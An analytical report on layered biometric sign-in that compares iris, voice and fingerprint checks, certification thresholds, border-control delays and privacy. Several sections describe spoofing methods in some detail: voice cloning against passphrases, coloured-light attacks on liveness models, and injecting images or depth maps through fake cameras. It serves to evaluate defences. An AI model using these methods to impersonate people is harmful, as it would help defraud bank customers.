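Lens detection results were better in the 2025 edition. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* reports that Dermalog's software was 99.99% accurate at detecting patterned lenses made with modern methods. The company also won the other tasks. One used the most common fakes that the payment company PayEye had seen or expected, including paper prints and artificial eyes, and another used irises that software had morphed. The organisers concluded that current methods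 can detect advanced lenses but that the payment and morphing tasks are still challenging. In a further test, laboratory staff tried to fool a complete system, but Dermalog was the only participant, so its result can't be compared with a rival's.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, got much worse results with five general-purpose image networks, the kind that many recent face liveness checks also build on. They collected 81,024 near-infrared eye images, about half of them of real eyes, and left one type of fake out of the training data each time. When the missing type was patterned lenses, the equal error rate was typically close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Limiting accepted lenses to 5% often meant rejecting more than 84% of real eyes. Results were similarly poor for paper prints and computer-generated irises.

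The same networks did far better when the fakes were familiar and only the camera and the people were new, with a lowest error of 1.79%. Extra training on iris images often helped in those tests, but it increased the error on unfamiliar fakes, from 34.8% to 49.7% for one network.

These findings do not contradict Dermalog's result, because Dermalog entered software built to detect fake irises, while Anand and colleagues deliberately tested general networks on types of fake that were missing from the training data. Someone choosing an iris check as a second layer should still ask how the product performs on fakes that its developer did not have, because an attacker can choose the fake after the product is on sale.

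For an attacker wearing adversarial glasses, the iris may be the most awkward second trait to fake. If one camera photographs both the face and the eyes, a printed iris held over the eyes would probably spoil the disguise, so the attacker would need a contact lens with the victim's iris pattern, which is a Level C fake. A separate iris reader is easier to attack, because the attacker can show each sensor a different object.

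### Voices

A voice check records speech and compares its characteristics with a stored description of the customer's voice. KQED's *Why Does My Bank Want My Voice to Login?* explains that the software looks for unique patterns in a short sample. FIDO notes that any recording of the customer may fool a system that accepts any words, while a system that expects a fixed phrase requires a recording of that phrase.

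Voice cloning removes much of that difference. A cloning program has usually been trained on many speakers to turn text into speech. Given a short recording of a new person, it computes a numerical description of that voice, much as a face network does for a face, and then generates speech in that voice from any text. An attacker can therefore produce the passphrase, or the random digits in a prompt, without having heard the victim say them. FIDO puts cheap, readily available tools that need only a short recording at Level B, and more sophisticated ones trained on long recordings at Level C. It expects these ratings to change as knowledge of attacks spreads.

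A voice check by telephone has a further weakness, because the bank does not control the microphone. An attacker can call from any phone and play synthetic speech straight into the line, whereas attacking a phone's fingerprint check requires having that phone. One person can also call many banks, or attack many customers, in a day.

Banks adopted voice checks before voice cloning was cheap. In 2016, HSBC offered voice and fingerprint identification to about 15 million customers in Britain, as Zillman (2016) reported in *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace ‘Biometric Banking’*. In 2023, a journalist used a cloned voice to get into his own bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. This single case is little evidence of how often such attacks work.

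*Baseline Systems for the First Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge* (Shim, Tak and colleagues, 2022) cites an equal error rate of 1.63% for a leading voice matcher on ordinary impostors, and 23.83% when the test included fake speech. Entrants in the challenge combined matchers with detectors of fake speech. *SASV 2022* (2022) reports that the best entry reached an equal error rate of 0.13%, lower than the matcher's error without any fakes. The organisers called the results extremely encouraging, and expected further research to depend on larger collections with more varied attacks and many more speakers.

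*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a large test with far more speakers than earlier ones, recorded in many different conditions. Contributors first tried their fakes against stand-in detectors, so they knew which ones were likely to work. The collection also included adversarial attacks for the first time, meaning speech with computed changes designed to mislead the software. The attacks badly compromised the organisers' baseline detectors. Entrants' systems did substantially better, but the damage to the baselines shows that a low error rate on older fakes is poor evidence of safety against an attacker who can test fakes in advance.

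Synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent around that time, according to the trade publication ABA Banking Journal (2026). These figures count attempts and suspicions, so they do not show how many cloned voices passed a voice check. Many fraudsters use AI to deceive people rather than voice checks. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, describes the theft of €95 million from the bank Fideuram through AI impersonation, which a better voice login would not necessarily have prevented.

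Many banks still offered voice login and called it safe in February 2026, according to the fraud blog Scamicide's *Scam of the day* (2026), which rejects the claim that it is safe. Some banks have added other checks to biometrics. Stearns Bank in the United States combines biometric login with further factors and with warning signs such as a change of device, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. JPMorganChase added an optional extra step to its mobile app after robbers broke into victims' phones and emptied their accounts. American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes* reports that 75% of new biometric users and more than half of existing ones turned it on. Chase's step protects phone biometrics rather than voice login, but it follows the same reasoning that a matching trait is no longer sufficient.

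### What one recording or one theft gives away

The value of a second trait depends partly on whether the attacker gets it along with the first.

| | Fingerprint | Iris | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest source | A print on the victim's own phone | A close infrared picture, or a sharp colour photo of light eyes | Any public recording |
| Does a video call supply it along with the face? | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
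| Replacements after a theft | Nine other fingers | One other eye | None |

Face matching needs much less detail than iris or fingerprint matching, so a video call may show enough to fake only the victim's face. Adults' pupils are about 63 mm apart, so if a call shows the victim's eyes 200 pixels apart, the picture has about 3.2 pixels per millimetre. An iris is about 12 mm wide and would cover 38 pixels, whereas iris systems normally work with well over 100. Fingerprint ridges are about half a millimetre apart, so a hand held at the same distance would have only 1.6 pixels per ridge, and at least two are needed to separate ridges. For its face tests, FIDO accepts pictures with 90 pixels between the eyes.

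A high-resolution portrait might show a light-coloured iris in enough detail to fake it. With the eyes 630 pixels apart, each iris would be 120 pixels wide. A close-up of a hand could likewise show its fingerprint ridges, and FIDO lists high-resolution photos of fingers among the Level B fakes for readers that use a camera.

A remote attacker can get both the face and a voice sample for cloning from one video call, so a voice check adds the least to face recognition against this kind of attacker. A fingerprint adds far more against a remote attacker than against a thief who has stolen the phone, because the print may be on the screen and the owner's face on social media. The phone-screen fakes in LivDet 2025 were made from prints left on screens. Unlike a fingerprint, an iris leaves no trace on the phone.

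Stolen traits are also hard to replace. Someone whose fingerprint is copied can enrol a different finger, and someone whose iris pattern is stolen can enrol the other eye. But a person has only one voice, and changing the passphrase does not help against a cloning tool that can say anything. Schuckers quotes a 2001 article by the security researcher Dorothy Denning: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." If a system reliably rejects everything except a living person, a stolen copy is useless and the trait does not need replacing. But Schuckers also says that detecting fakes is still an unsolved problem, and until it is solved, an unnoticed theft can keep weakening every system where the victim has enrolled the same trait.

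## Measuring what an attack costs

A fake that works half the time is more dangerous if anyone can make it in an afternoon than if it takes an expert a month. Testers therefore look at how hard an attack is as well as how often it succeeds. Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014), in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, warn that even a system that recognises 99% of fakes may be unsafe, because one "golden fake" may beat it every time.

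### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, scores an attack by adding up points for five factors. The table shows the main point values and two rough, illustrative scores for attacks on a stolen phone that allows only a few attempts.

| Factor | Points | Printed photo | Custom silicone mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4; over six months 19 | 0 | 4 |
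| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 4 | 18 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" ability could carry out the attack. The next bands are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19) and "high" (20 to 24). The photo is basic and the mask moderate, but the mask's score depends on the tester's judgement. Ordering a mask takes no skill, and a tester might count it as specialised equipment, which would make the total 12, or enhanced-basic. Money counts only indirectly, mainly through the equipment.

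Evaluators of biometric systems add a sixth factor, the difficulty of obtaining the victim's trait. They may also score an attack twice, once for the work of discovering it and once for carrying it out. *European requirements for biometric products*, a working draft from the European standards body CEN, separates these two phases. Publishing an attack removes much of the work of discovery for later attackers. The FIDO Alliance merges the phases and assumes that the attacker knows the public information about the product and has easy access to it, since anyone can buy one to practise on.

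This way of scoring can understate the value of a second trait, because it rates the attack as a whole. Suppose the attacker with the mask also has to mould a copy of the victim's fingerprint, which takes up to a week and some skill. Making both fakes may still take less than a month, the attacker is still only proficient, and the equipment is already bespoke. The five-factor total stays at 18, although the attacker now has to find a fingerprint and both fakes have to work. The sixth factor would account for the difficulty of finding the print, and a measured success rate would reflect the need for both fakes to work.

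### What a product has to pass

The ISO standard for testing liveness checks describes how to run and report a test, but sets no pass mark. Laboratories that test to it offer levels that limit the work and materials that go into each fake, typically to about a day and $30 at Level 1, and several days and $300 at Level 2. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, quotes an executive of the American laboratory iBeta who sees growing interest in Level 3.

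These ISO tests often cover only the liveness check. FIDO's certification tests the whole system, including the matcher (iBeta, 2022). The laboratory enrols 15 people and chooses 14 kinds of fake, six from Level A and eight from Level B. It makes one fake of each kind for each person and tries each fake ten times, for 150 tries per kind and 2,100 in all.

| Scheme | Largest share of fakes a system may accept |
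|---|---|
| FIDO, BioLevel 1 and 1+ | 15% of each kind |
| FIDO, BioLevel 2 and 2+ | 7% of each kind |
| FIDO, remote face checks against an identity document | 7% of each kind and 4% overall |
| Android Class 3 (strongest) | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 20% overall, 20% of Level A, 30% of Level B, 40% of any one kind |
| Android Class 1 | 30% overall, 30% of Level A, 40% of Level B, 40% of any one kind |
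| NIST, 2024 draft guidelines | Below 15% (recommended) |

The figures for Classes 1 and 2 come from Android's documentation. Phones with a Class 1 sensor must ask for the PIN or password after 24 hours, four idle hours or three failed attempts, according to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports the view that even the limit for the top class is too loose, and that a sensor should accept closer to 1% of fakes to count as strong.

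The NIST figure comes from a comment by the liveness company FaceTec, which quotes the draft and urges a limit of zero. The draft only recommended a liveness check for signing in. The final version requires one for face authentication, according to iProov (2025), which also sells liveness checks.

As with masks, repeated tries help the attacker. Over five independent tries, a fake at the 15% limit would succeed in 56% of cases, and one at the 7% limit in 30%. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set a general limit of 100 failed attempts, partly with six-digit codes in mind. A hundred guesses at such a code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, far lower than the chance for a fake at the FIDO limit.

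If tries with the same fake tend to have the same result, a system can pass the test while giving one person no protection against that fake. At the 7% limit, a system may accept 10 of the 150 tries for one kind of fake, and all ten could come from a single person whose fake worked every time.

A test on a small number of people leaves the true error rate uncertain even when no fakes get through. iProov reports that its product accepted no fakes in iBeta's Level 1 and Level 2 tests or in FIDO's. Under FIDO's rule for matching errors, if a test on *n* independent cases finds no errors, the true rate is below 1.61/*n* with 80% confidence. For 15 people, that limit is 10.7%, so a perfect result for one kind of fake is compatible with about one user in ten being vulnerable to it.

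### The missing adversarial patterns

FIDO's examples of face fakes are prints, photos and videos on screens, paper masks and deepfake videos shown on a device. Its certification does not test silicone masks or 3D-printed faces, which are Level C. None of the examples is a pattern computed to mislead a recognition model. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) traces the first physical adversarial attack on face recognition, a pair of printed glasses frames, to 2016, so the omission is not due to the attack being new.

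The rules allow tests with such patterns. Four of the eight Level B fakes must suit the technology of the product under test, and the laboratory chooses those four with FIDO's approval. A laboratory could propose adversarial glasses, but the rules don't require it to, so a certificate is not evidence that a product resists them.

FIDO's rules for products that check several traits have a similar gap. The laboratory makes fakes of every trait and presents them together. FIDO mentions combining one fake with the attacker's own second trait only as a possible future test. A fake finger usually matches better than the attacker's own, but using two fakes gives the liveness checks two chances to detect the attack. An attacker who wears adversarial glasses and uses their own finger avoids both.

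### AdvColor

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers focus too much on attacks that people can't see. Many doors have no guard, so an obvious attack may work just as well if it is cheap. Their attack, AdvColor, shines coloured light on a printed photo of the victim, using software to compute the colour that misleads the liveness check. It is a presentation attack because there is no live face, but computing the colour this way is a method taken from adversarial attacks.

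The software needs only the check's answer, "live" or "fake", for each colour it tries. It needed about 24,000 answers per photo on average to find colours that would still work under changes in brightness, distance and angle. A real device would lock long before that, so the attacker has to practise on a copy of the system. Some colours also worked on many different photos, which would spare an attacker most of the searching.

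For the physical test, the team photographed lit prints with an iPhone and sent the pictures to a system built from research software, with a liveness check, a quality check and a matcher. Under ordinary light, the liveness check passed 7% of the prints. With computed light colours and the best camera position, it passed 96%, and the attack's overall success rate was 88%. The paper is ambiguous about whether the 88% is a share of all photos. Its formal definition counts only photos that had already passed the liveness and quality checks, in which case fewer than 88% of all photos got through. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38.

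The defence failed because it relied on the colours of a picture to reveal whether its subject was paper or skin. The liveness model had learned to estimate depth from the colour picture alone, whereas a depth camera would still have measured a flat sheet.

The attack did much worse on commercial software. Cao and colleagues sent 500 photos taken under randomly chosen colours to the liveness checks of two companies, which passed 10.6% and 3.2%. The rates were low partly because the team could not compute colours to fool these products. The companies also had simple safeguards that the research system lacked. One product often rejected faces in coloured light before the liveness check began. Training the research model on coloured pictures helped only a little, as a new attack still fooled it 85% of the time in simulation.

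Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry. 78% thought visible attacks of this kind were more harmful than nearly invisible changes to pixels, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All of them said cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening, and half said customers had already reported visible attacks. The survey is weak evidence of what experts think because the team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them descriptions of the attacks that included AdvColor and its results. Some of the published percentages, such as 96%, are also impossible with 40 respondents.

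### The published attacks side by side

| Attack | What the attacker needed | Stated price | Knowledge of the system | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo (Which?) | A photo of the owner | – | None | 133 of 208 phones |
| AdvColor (Cao and colleagues) | A printed photo and a coloured lamp | Under $38 for lamp and tripod | The liveness check's answers | 88% on research software; 3.2% and 10.6% past two commercial liveness checks |
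| Red Bleed (Hu and colleagues) | Infrared video of the victim and a modified display | Under $400 | None of the matcher's workings | All 1,320 attempts on Windows Hello before the 2025 patch |
| Custom mask (Chen and colleagues) | A mask of the victim | About $2,000 | None | 64% of attempts on 12 phone and tablet models |
| DepthFake (Wu and colleagues) | One photo, a print and an infrared projector | – | The same camera model and the colour liveness scores | 61% of video frames on an access-control device |
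| 3D-printed face pieces (Yang and colleagues) | Colour 3D printing fitted to the attacker's face | – | None of the device's inner workings | 23 of 50 attackers on a device with a depth camera |
| Adversarial glasses in infrared (Cohen and Sharif) | Printed glasses frames | – | Everything about the matcher | 78% of impersonation pictures, with no liveness check |

The success rates in the table are shares of different things (phone models, attempts, video frames, pictures and attackers), so readers can't use them to rank the attacks. The prices leave out labour and the cost of getting the victim's data.

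Presentation attacks have the strongest record against commercial products. Photos, masks and Red Bleed all worked on them without requiring inside knowledge. Among the attacks on a live face, only the 3D-printed pieces did the same.

Some attacks also cost less per victim when repeated. An attacker can reuse a Red Bleed display on any number of victims, as long as they have a video of each, but must get a new mask for every victim. If a thief attacked ten people, the display would cost at most $40 per person and the masks $2,000 each.

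### Going around the sensor

The security company CyberArk discovered the Windows Hello flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2021. An attacker needed only one infrared image of the user, replayed through a fake USB camera, because Windows treated data from any device that identified itself as a camera as if it came from a lens. The image only had to be in the right format, whereas Red Bleed had to produce one that looked right to a real infrared camera.

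A depth sensor adds little if its data travels over the same unprotected connection as the camera's image. Software can estimate the depth of a face from one photo, as it did for DepthFake, and an attacker could send the estimated depth map over that connection without projecting any dots. The depth map would match the photo it was derived from, so a check for mismatches between sensors might miss the forgery.

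Remote identity checks are especially exposed because users film themselves on their own phone or laptop, so an attacker controls the device and can practise on it undisturbed. A rough Common Criteria score for an attacker with a ready-made tool might be 1 for a week's preparation, 3 for some skill, 1 for easy access and 0 for the rest. The total of 5 points is close to the printed photo's score and far below the mask's, whatever sensors the phone has.

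Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, describes liveness checks as "fairly mature" in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. The article says the industry's main fear in 2026 is injection, in which attackers insert false data in front of the app, inside it or after it. Most attacks target Android devices, though Apple's are vulnerable too. Ingenium has an interest in the subject because it sells tests for such attacks, but it is plausible that attackers have more reason to avoid the camera as fooling it gets harder.

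Certification is only beginning to cover injection attacks. For remote face checks, FIDO requires the vendor to describe its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the description without trying an attack. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 provides for tests. iProov's product passed one at the specification's "High" level, and the specification will be the starting point for an international standard, according to a news item on the FIDO Alliance's website. An earlier CEN draft included a method for rating injection attacks by effort. iBeta announced its own injection tests in June 2026. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that NIST's revised guidelines also introduced requirements for detecting injection.

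The most direct defence is to make the camera prove that it took the picture. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the camera's chip and certifies the matching public key. For each sign-in, the computer sends the camera a new random number. The camera takes the picture and uses its secret key to sign the picture and the number together. The computer then checks the signature with the public key. A fake camera has no certified key, a changed picture no longer matches its signature, and an old recording was signed with a different number. NIST requires random numbers of at least 64 bits when a device proves its identity this way. That allows about 18 billion billion values, too many for an attacker to collect answers in advance.

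Signing sensor data is practical when one company controls both the sensor and the device, as on many phones. A bank that checks customers through a web browser has to accept ordinary webcams, which have no signing key. The bank can instead look for signs that someone has tampered with the device or the video, or issue a challenge that is hard to answer with prepared material. FIDO's examples are projecting colours onto the face in a random order and asking the user to say a phrase they could not know beforehand. FIDO expects these challenges to work best against less sophisticated attackers, since an attacker with fast enough software could generate the right reflections or lip movements during the call.

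Signing a picture doesn't make the scene in it trustworthy, because the camera signs whatever it photographs, including a mask or a live attacker in patterned glasses.

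## Effects on ease of use and access

Every additional check sometimes rejects the right person, and some checks also take noticeable time. Extra sensors add little delay, because a device can capture a depth map and an infrared image at the same time as the colour image, and an echo check adds only a fraction of a second. A second biometric check, such as a fingerprint or a spoken phrase, requires an extra action that some people cannot perform.

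### When every layer must pass

Suppose a bank's app requires customers to pass a liveness check, a face match and a fingerprint match, and each wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users. If the errors are independent, the app will wrongly reject 5.9% of genuine users, or about 59 in every 1,000. To keep the total at 2%, each check could reject only 0.67%, and loosening the thresholds that far would let in more fakes. The same applies to three sensors that can each block entry.

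The harm from false rejections depends on why people fail. If the cause is chance, such as a blink or a damp finger, most of them get in on the second try, and about 3.5 customers in 1,000 fail twice. If the cause is permanent, such as a worn fingertip, trying again doesn't help, and the same 59 in 1,000 fail every time. Fewer people fail overall if the layers tend to reject the same people.

### What the Homeland Security trials measured

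The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial face checks with volunteers at a facility in Maryland. Its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally included 18 liveness checks for people who prove their identity from home. Six were active checks, which ask the user to do something, such as turn their head or move the phone. The other 12 were passive and only analyse a picture.

According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems met DHS's minimum threshold for BPCER, the share of real people rejected, but only one met the minimum threshold for APCER, the share of fakes accepted. Of the six active systems, two met the BPCER threshold and three met the APCER threshold. The active systems therefore did somewhat better against fakes than the passive ones but rejected more real people.

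DHS kept the companies anonymous, but three identified their own results, presumably because they were good.

| Company | Type | Real people rejected | Fakes accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 6% | 0% | About 18 seconds |

The choice of product can greatly affect how many genuine users a layered system rejects. If Idemia's check replaced the liveness check in the bank example, and the other two layers each still rejected 2% of genuine customers, the app would turn away 8.6% of them. With Paravision's check, it would turn away about 4.4%.

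Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy's system was the only one to stop every fake, but that it exceeded the 5% threshold for rejecting real people. The RIVR trial used three classes of attack, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the system would stop other kinds of fake.

Paravision's claim that its passive system is about ten times faster than the best active one compares two different measurements. The active system's 23 seconds cover the whole transaction, including the time the user spends following instructions, while Paravision's 2.3 seconds cover only the software's running time on pictures that DHS had already collected. Users of a passive check still have to hold up the phone and take the picture, so the real difference is smaller.

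An earlier DHS trial, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, found similarly wide differences. Two active and two passive systems stopped every fake, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, but one system had an error rate of 88% on screens and printouts. Errors also varied significantly with smartphone model, for both real users and fakes. A bank that tests a check on only a few recent phones may not learn how often the check rejects customers with other models.

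DHS has also tested equipment for staffed checkpoints. Biometric Update's *DHS ‘very pleased’ with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D* reports that 364 volunteers made 4,368 individual assessments at its first Biometric Technology Rally in 2018, where they tried systems that recognised either the face alone or the face and iris together. The second rally, in 2019, measured failed captures, collection times and satisfaction. Its results suggested that face recognition was best for fast processing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing*, but iris cameras may have become faster since then.

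### People who cannot use a check

Fingerprint readers need clear ridges, but years of manual work wear ridges down, skin becomes drier with age, and some skin diseases and cancer medicines can remove the pattern altogether. Some people have no fingers. Iris cameras have trouble with drooping eyelids and involuntary eye movements, and a few people are born without an iris. Blind people may find it hard to point their eyes at the camera. Voice checks exclude people who cannot speak and may reject someone who stammers or has a cold.

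An average error rate can hide these problems. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 customers do heavy manual work, and the fingerprint reader rejects 20% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The reader rejects about 2% of customers overall, the same as one that rejects 2% of every group, but the manual workers are 20 times as likely as other customers to be rejected. Requiring more traits adds more groups with high rejection rates. Someone with worn fingerprints and someone who cannot speak would both pass a face check, but neither could pass a system that also required a fingerprint and a voice sample.

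In an active liveness check, a person with a stiff neck may be unable to turn their head as asked, and a user with poor sight may not see the instructions. Paravision reports that active systems in the earlier DHS trial made more errors with older users, while passive systems performed consistently across demographic groups. Paravision sells a passive system, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the finding is plausible because active checks depend on quick and accurate movement.

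There is less evidence on skin tone. Idemia says its liveness check caught every fake in each gender, race and skin-tone group of the earlier trial (Biometric Update, *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*). That result shows equal protection against fakes, but not whether the check accepts real people of every skin tone equally often. For matching a selfie to an identity document, the better systems performed consistently across demographic groups and phone types, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

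These trials concerned remote checks on smartphones, so the results do not carry over to depth and infrared cameras. Near-infrared light should reduce differences between complexions. But a liveness network learns what a real face looks like from its training pictures. If nearly all of them show people from one region, it may make more mistakes with everyone else, whatever the sensor. An operator can detect this only by measuring BPCER separately for each group, with enough people in each for the figures to be meaningful.

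Offering another way to verify people who cannot use a particular biometric trait solves much of the access problem, but each alternative also gives impostors another check to attack.

### Missing sensors

An update can add software defences to an existing device, but it cannot add a depth or infrared camera. Most Android phones use a single ordinary camera for face unlock, and many laptops have no infrared camera. A phone maker has to pay for the extra part in every phone it sells, including those whose buyers never use face unlock. At a hypothetical price of $5 each, depth modules for ten million phones would cost $50 million.

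A bank doesn't choose its customers' phones, so if it required a depth reading, customers without the sensor would need a new phone or another way to sign in. Fingerprint readers are more common on phones than depth sensors, so a second biometric trait can be easier to require than a second face sensor. Echo checks, which use sound, need no new parts, but they work poorly on phone models missing from their training data.

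At a door or a border gate, the operator buys the equipment and thousands of people share it, so the price per person is low. The operator still has to install enough units and keep them working.

### Face and fingerprints at Europe's borders

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) requires a very large number of people to provide two biometric traits. It replaces passport stamps for visitors from outside the EU and the associated Schengen countries. Travellers give four fingerprints and a facial image at their first crossing, according to EY's *Entry/Exit System fully operational as of 10 April 2026*. Later crossings should be quicker but still include a biometric check.

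The European Commission says registration in the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) takes 70 seconds on average when the system works at full capacity. Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, gives roughly 90 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for the old passport check. Some of the extra time is spent creating the traveller's record, so neither figure is the time taken by fingerprinting alone.

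An extra minute or so per person can produce a long queue. If 300 travellers an hour arrive at four border desks and each check takes 20 seconds, the desks can handle 720 people an hour and a queue hardly forms. If each check takes 90 seconds, the desks can handle only 160 people an hour, so 140 people are waiting after one hour and 280 after two. The last person in that queue will wait an hour and three quarters.

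Countries introduced the system in stages from 12 October 2025, registering a growing share of eligible travellers. Airports and airlines reported these waits:

| Date | Stage | Reported wait at busy times |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10% of travellers registered | Up to 3 hours |
| February 2026 | 35% | Up to 2 hours |
| Late March 2026 | 50% | Regularly up to 2 hours |
| 10 April 2026 | Full operation | 2 to 3 hours |
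| July 2026 | Summer peak | Up to 5 hours |
| 6 September 2026 | Emergency flexibility ends | Up to 150 minutes in Prague, 41 minutes at Paris Charles de Gaulle |

The first figure comes from *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025), a statement by ACI Europe, the European airports' association. IATA (2026), the international airline association, published the February figure jointly with ACI Europe and Airlines for Europe (A4E). A4E (2026) gives the March figure. A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026) gives the April figure and describes a flight to Britain that was missing 51 passengers at departure. The July figure is from DW's *EU border check system causes summer travel chaos* (2026), and the September figures are from Corry.

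These are peak waits at the worst-affected airports, so they don't show how long the average traveller waited, and businesses that lose money when passengers miss flights reported most of them. The waits also didn't rise steadily with the share of people registered. They were longer in December, at 10%, than in February, at 35%. Seasonal traffic may explain part of this difference. ACI Europe also blamed outages, missing self-service kiosks, automated gates that couldn't yet handle the new process, and too few border guards, so the sensors themselves may be a small part of the problem.

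The Commission rated the central database much more highly. By April, the database had recorded more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, according to *Carriers Working Group of 14 April 2026* (2026), a summary from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system. About one crossing in 1,900 was refused, but the summary does not show how many refusals resulted from a fingerprint or face match. In May, the Commission again called the central system stable, with no major issues (eu-LISA, 2026). Queues can still be long when the database is reliable, because kiosks can be out of order.

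Border authorities responded to the queues by suspending biometric checks. On 10 April they were already making extensive use of partial suspensions, which let officers process travellers without capturing a face or fingerprints. In August, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were switching the system off when it was overwhelmed. This helped passengers, but it also removed the extra layer of security at predictable times, so an impostor could choose to travel on a busy day, such as a Saturday in July.

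In July, nine European countries asked the EU to ease the checks (Euronews, 2026, *Nine European countries urge EU to ease EES border checks*), but the emergency flexibility expired on 6 September. In October, airports and airlines asked for partial suspension to become permanent and for an end to "double verification" of travellers (CAPA, *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes*). The travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" on 2 December (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). If registration were the main cause of the queues, they should shorten as more visitors return with a record already on file, but complaints continued more than a year after the launch.

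### What users will accept

In the 2025 DHS rally, 93% of volunteers were satisfied with Idemia's 23-second check and 96.3% with Identy's, which took about 18 seconds. People evidently don't mind spending that long on an identity check they do once, for example to open an account. But someone who unlocks a phone 50 times a day would spend about 19 minutes a day on a 23-second check. The rally measured satisfaction only for active systems, so it can't show whether users would have preferred a passive one. It also didn't test several biometric checks in a row.

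Most of JPMorganChase's biometric users turned on its optional extra login step. Many people will accept some inconvenience to protect their money, at least when they can choose it. Users had no such choice with the Windows Hello patch, which made face sign-in unreliable in the dark and led to many complaints.

### Asking for a second trait only when the risk is high

A system can keep most sign-ins quick by asking for a second trait only in risky situations, such as a large payment or a new device. Suppose a bank flags 5% of ordinary sign-ins, and the second check takes 20 seconds and rejects 2% of genuine users. The check then adds an average of one second per sign-in and wrongly rejects one sign-in in 1,000. If the bank also flags 80% of attempts by attackers who have already fooled the face matcher, and the second check stops 90% of those flagged, it stops 72% of these attempts overall.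 Attackers will try to avoid being flagged, for instance by using the victim's own phone or keeping payments small, so the real figure may be lower.

A system can ask for a fingerprint only when the face score is doubtful. This example uses the invented matchers from the earlier comparison of fusion rules. Their scores average 1 for genuine users and 0 for impostors, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The system accepts a face score of 0.927 or more without a fingerprint and rejects any face score below 0.557. For scores in between, it asks for a fingerprint, which must score at least 0.557.

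| Rule | Genuine users rejected | Ordinary impostors accepted | Perfect fake face with attacker's own finger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits always required | 13.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Finger only if the face score is doubtful | 9.3% | 0.2% | 60.7% |

When a high face score lets users skip the fingerprint reader, about 60% of genuine users never have to touch it, and fewer of them fail overall. But a perfect fake face usually scores high enough to skip the reader too, so the rule removes the second check in the case it was meant to cover. A live attacker whose patterned glasses produce a high score would also skip the reader.

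The trigger for the second check should be something a good fake face cannot change, such as the size of the payment or how long the device has been linked to the account. People who cannot use the second trait are then turned away mainly on important occasions. A customer with worn fingerprints could check their balance every day but be unable to move their savings, unless the bank had already set up another check for them.

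## Privacy and data protection law

A bank can check a customer's fingerprint only if the customer's phone or the bank's own database already holds a record of it. Every customer therefore has to record a print, although impostors will target very few of them. Extra sensors also record everyone who uses them. The effect on privacy depends on what each sensor or check records, who keeps the data and for how long.

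### What each layer records

| Layer | What it records | What else the data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | The shape of the face | Features typical of some genetic conditions |
| Near-infrared camera | Reflected infrared light | Veins just under the skin; a usable picture of someone in the dark |
| Thermal camera | The temperature of the skin | Fever, recent exercise |
| Echo check | Reflected sound, and anything else the microphone picks up | Facial expressions, nearby conversations |
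| Voice | Speech | Sex, rough age, accent, mood, some illnesses |
| Iris | A close-up of the eye | Some eye diseases and past surgery |
| Fingerprint | The ridges of the skin | Little by itself, but it can match police and border records |

Some of these readings reveal less about a person than an ordinary photo. People of different complexions look more alike in near-infrared light, and an echo check that works above 12 kHz can filter out speech immediately. But operators have a reason to use the extra information. Singh and colleagues review methods that improve recognition by adding "soft" attributes, such as sex or height, which cannot identify anyone on their own.

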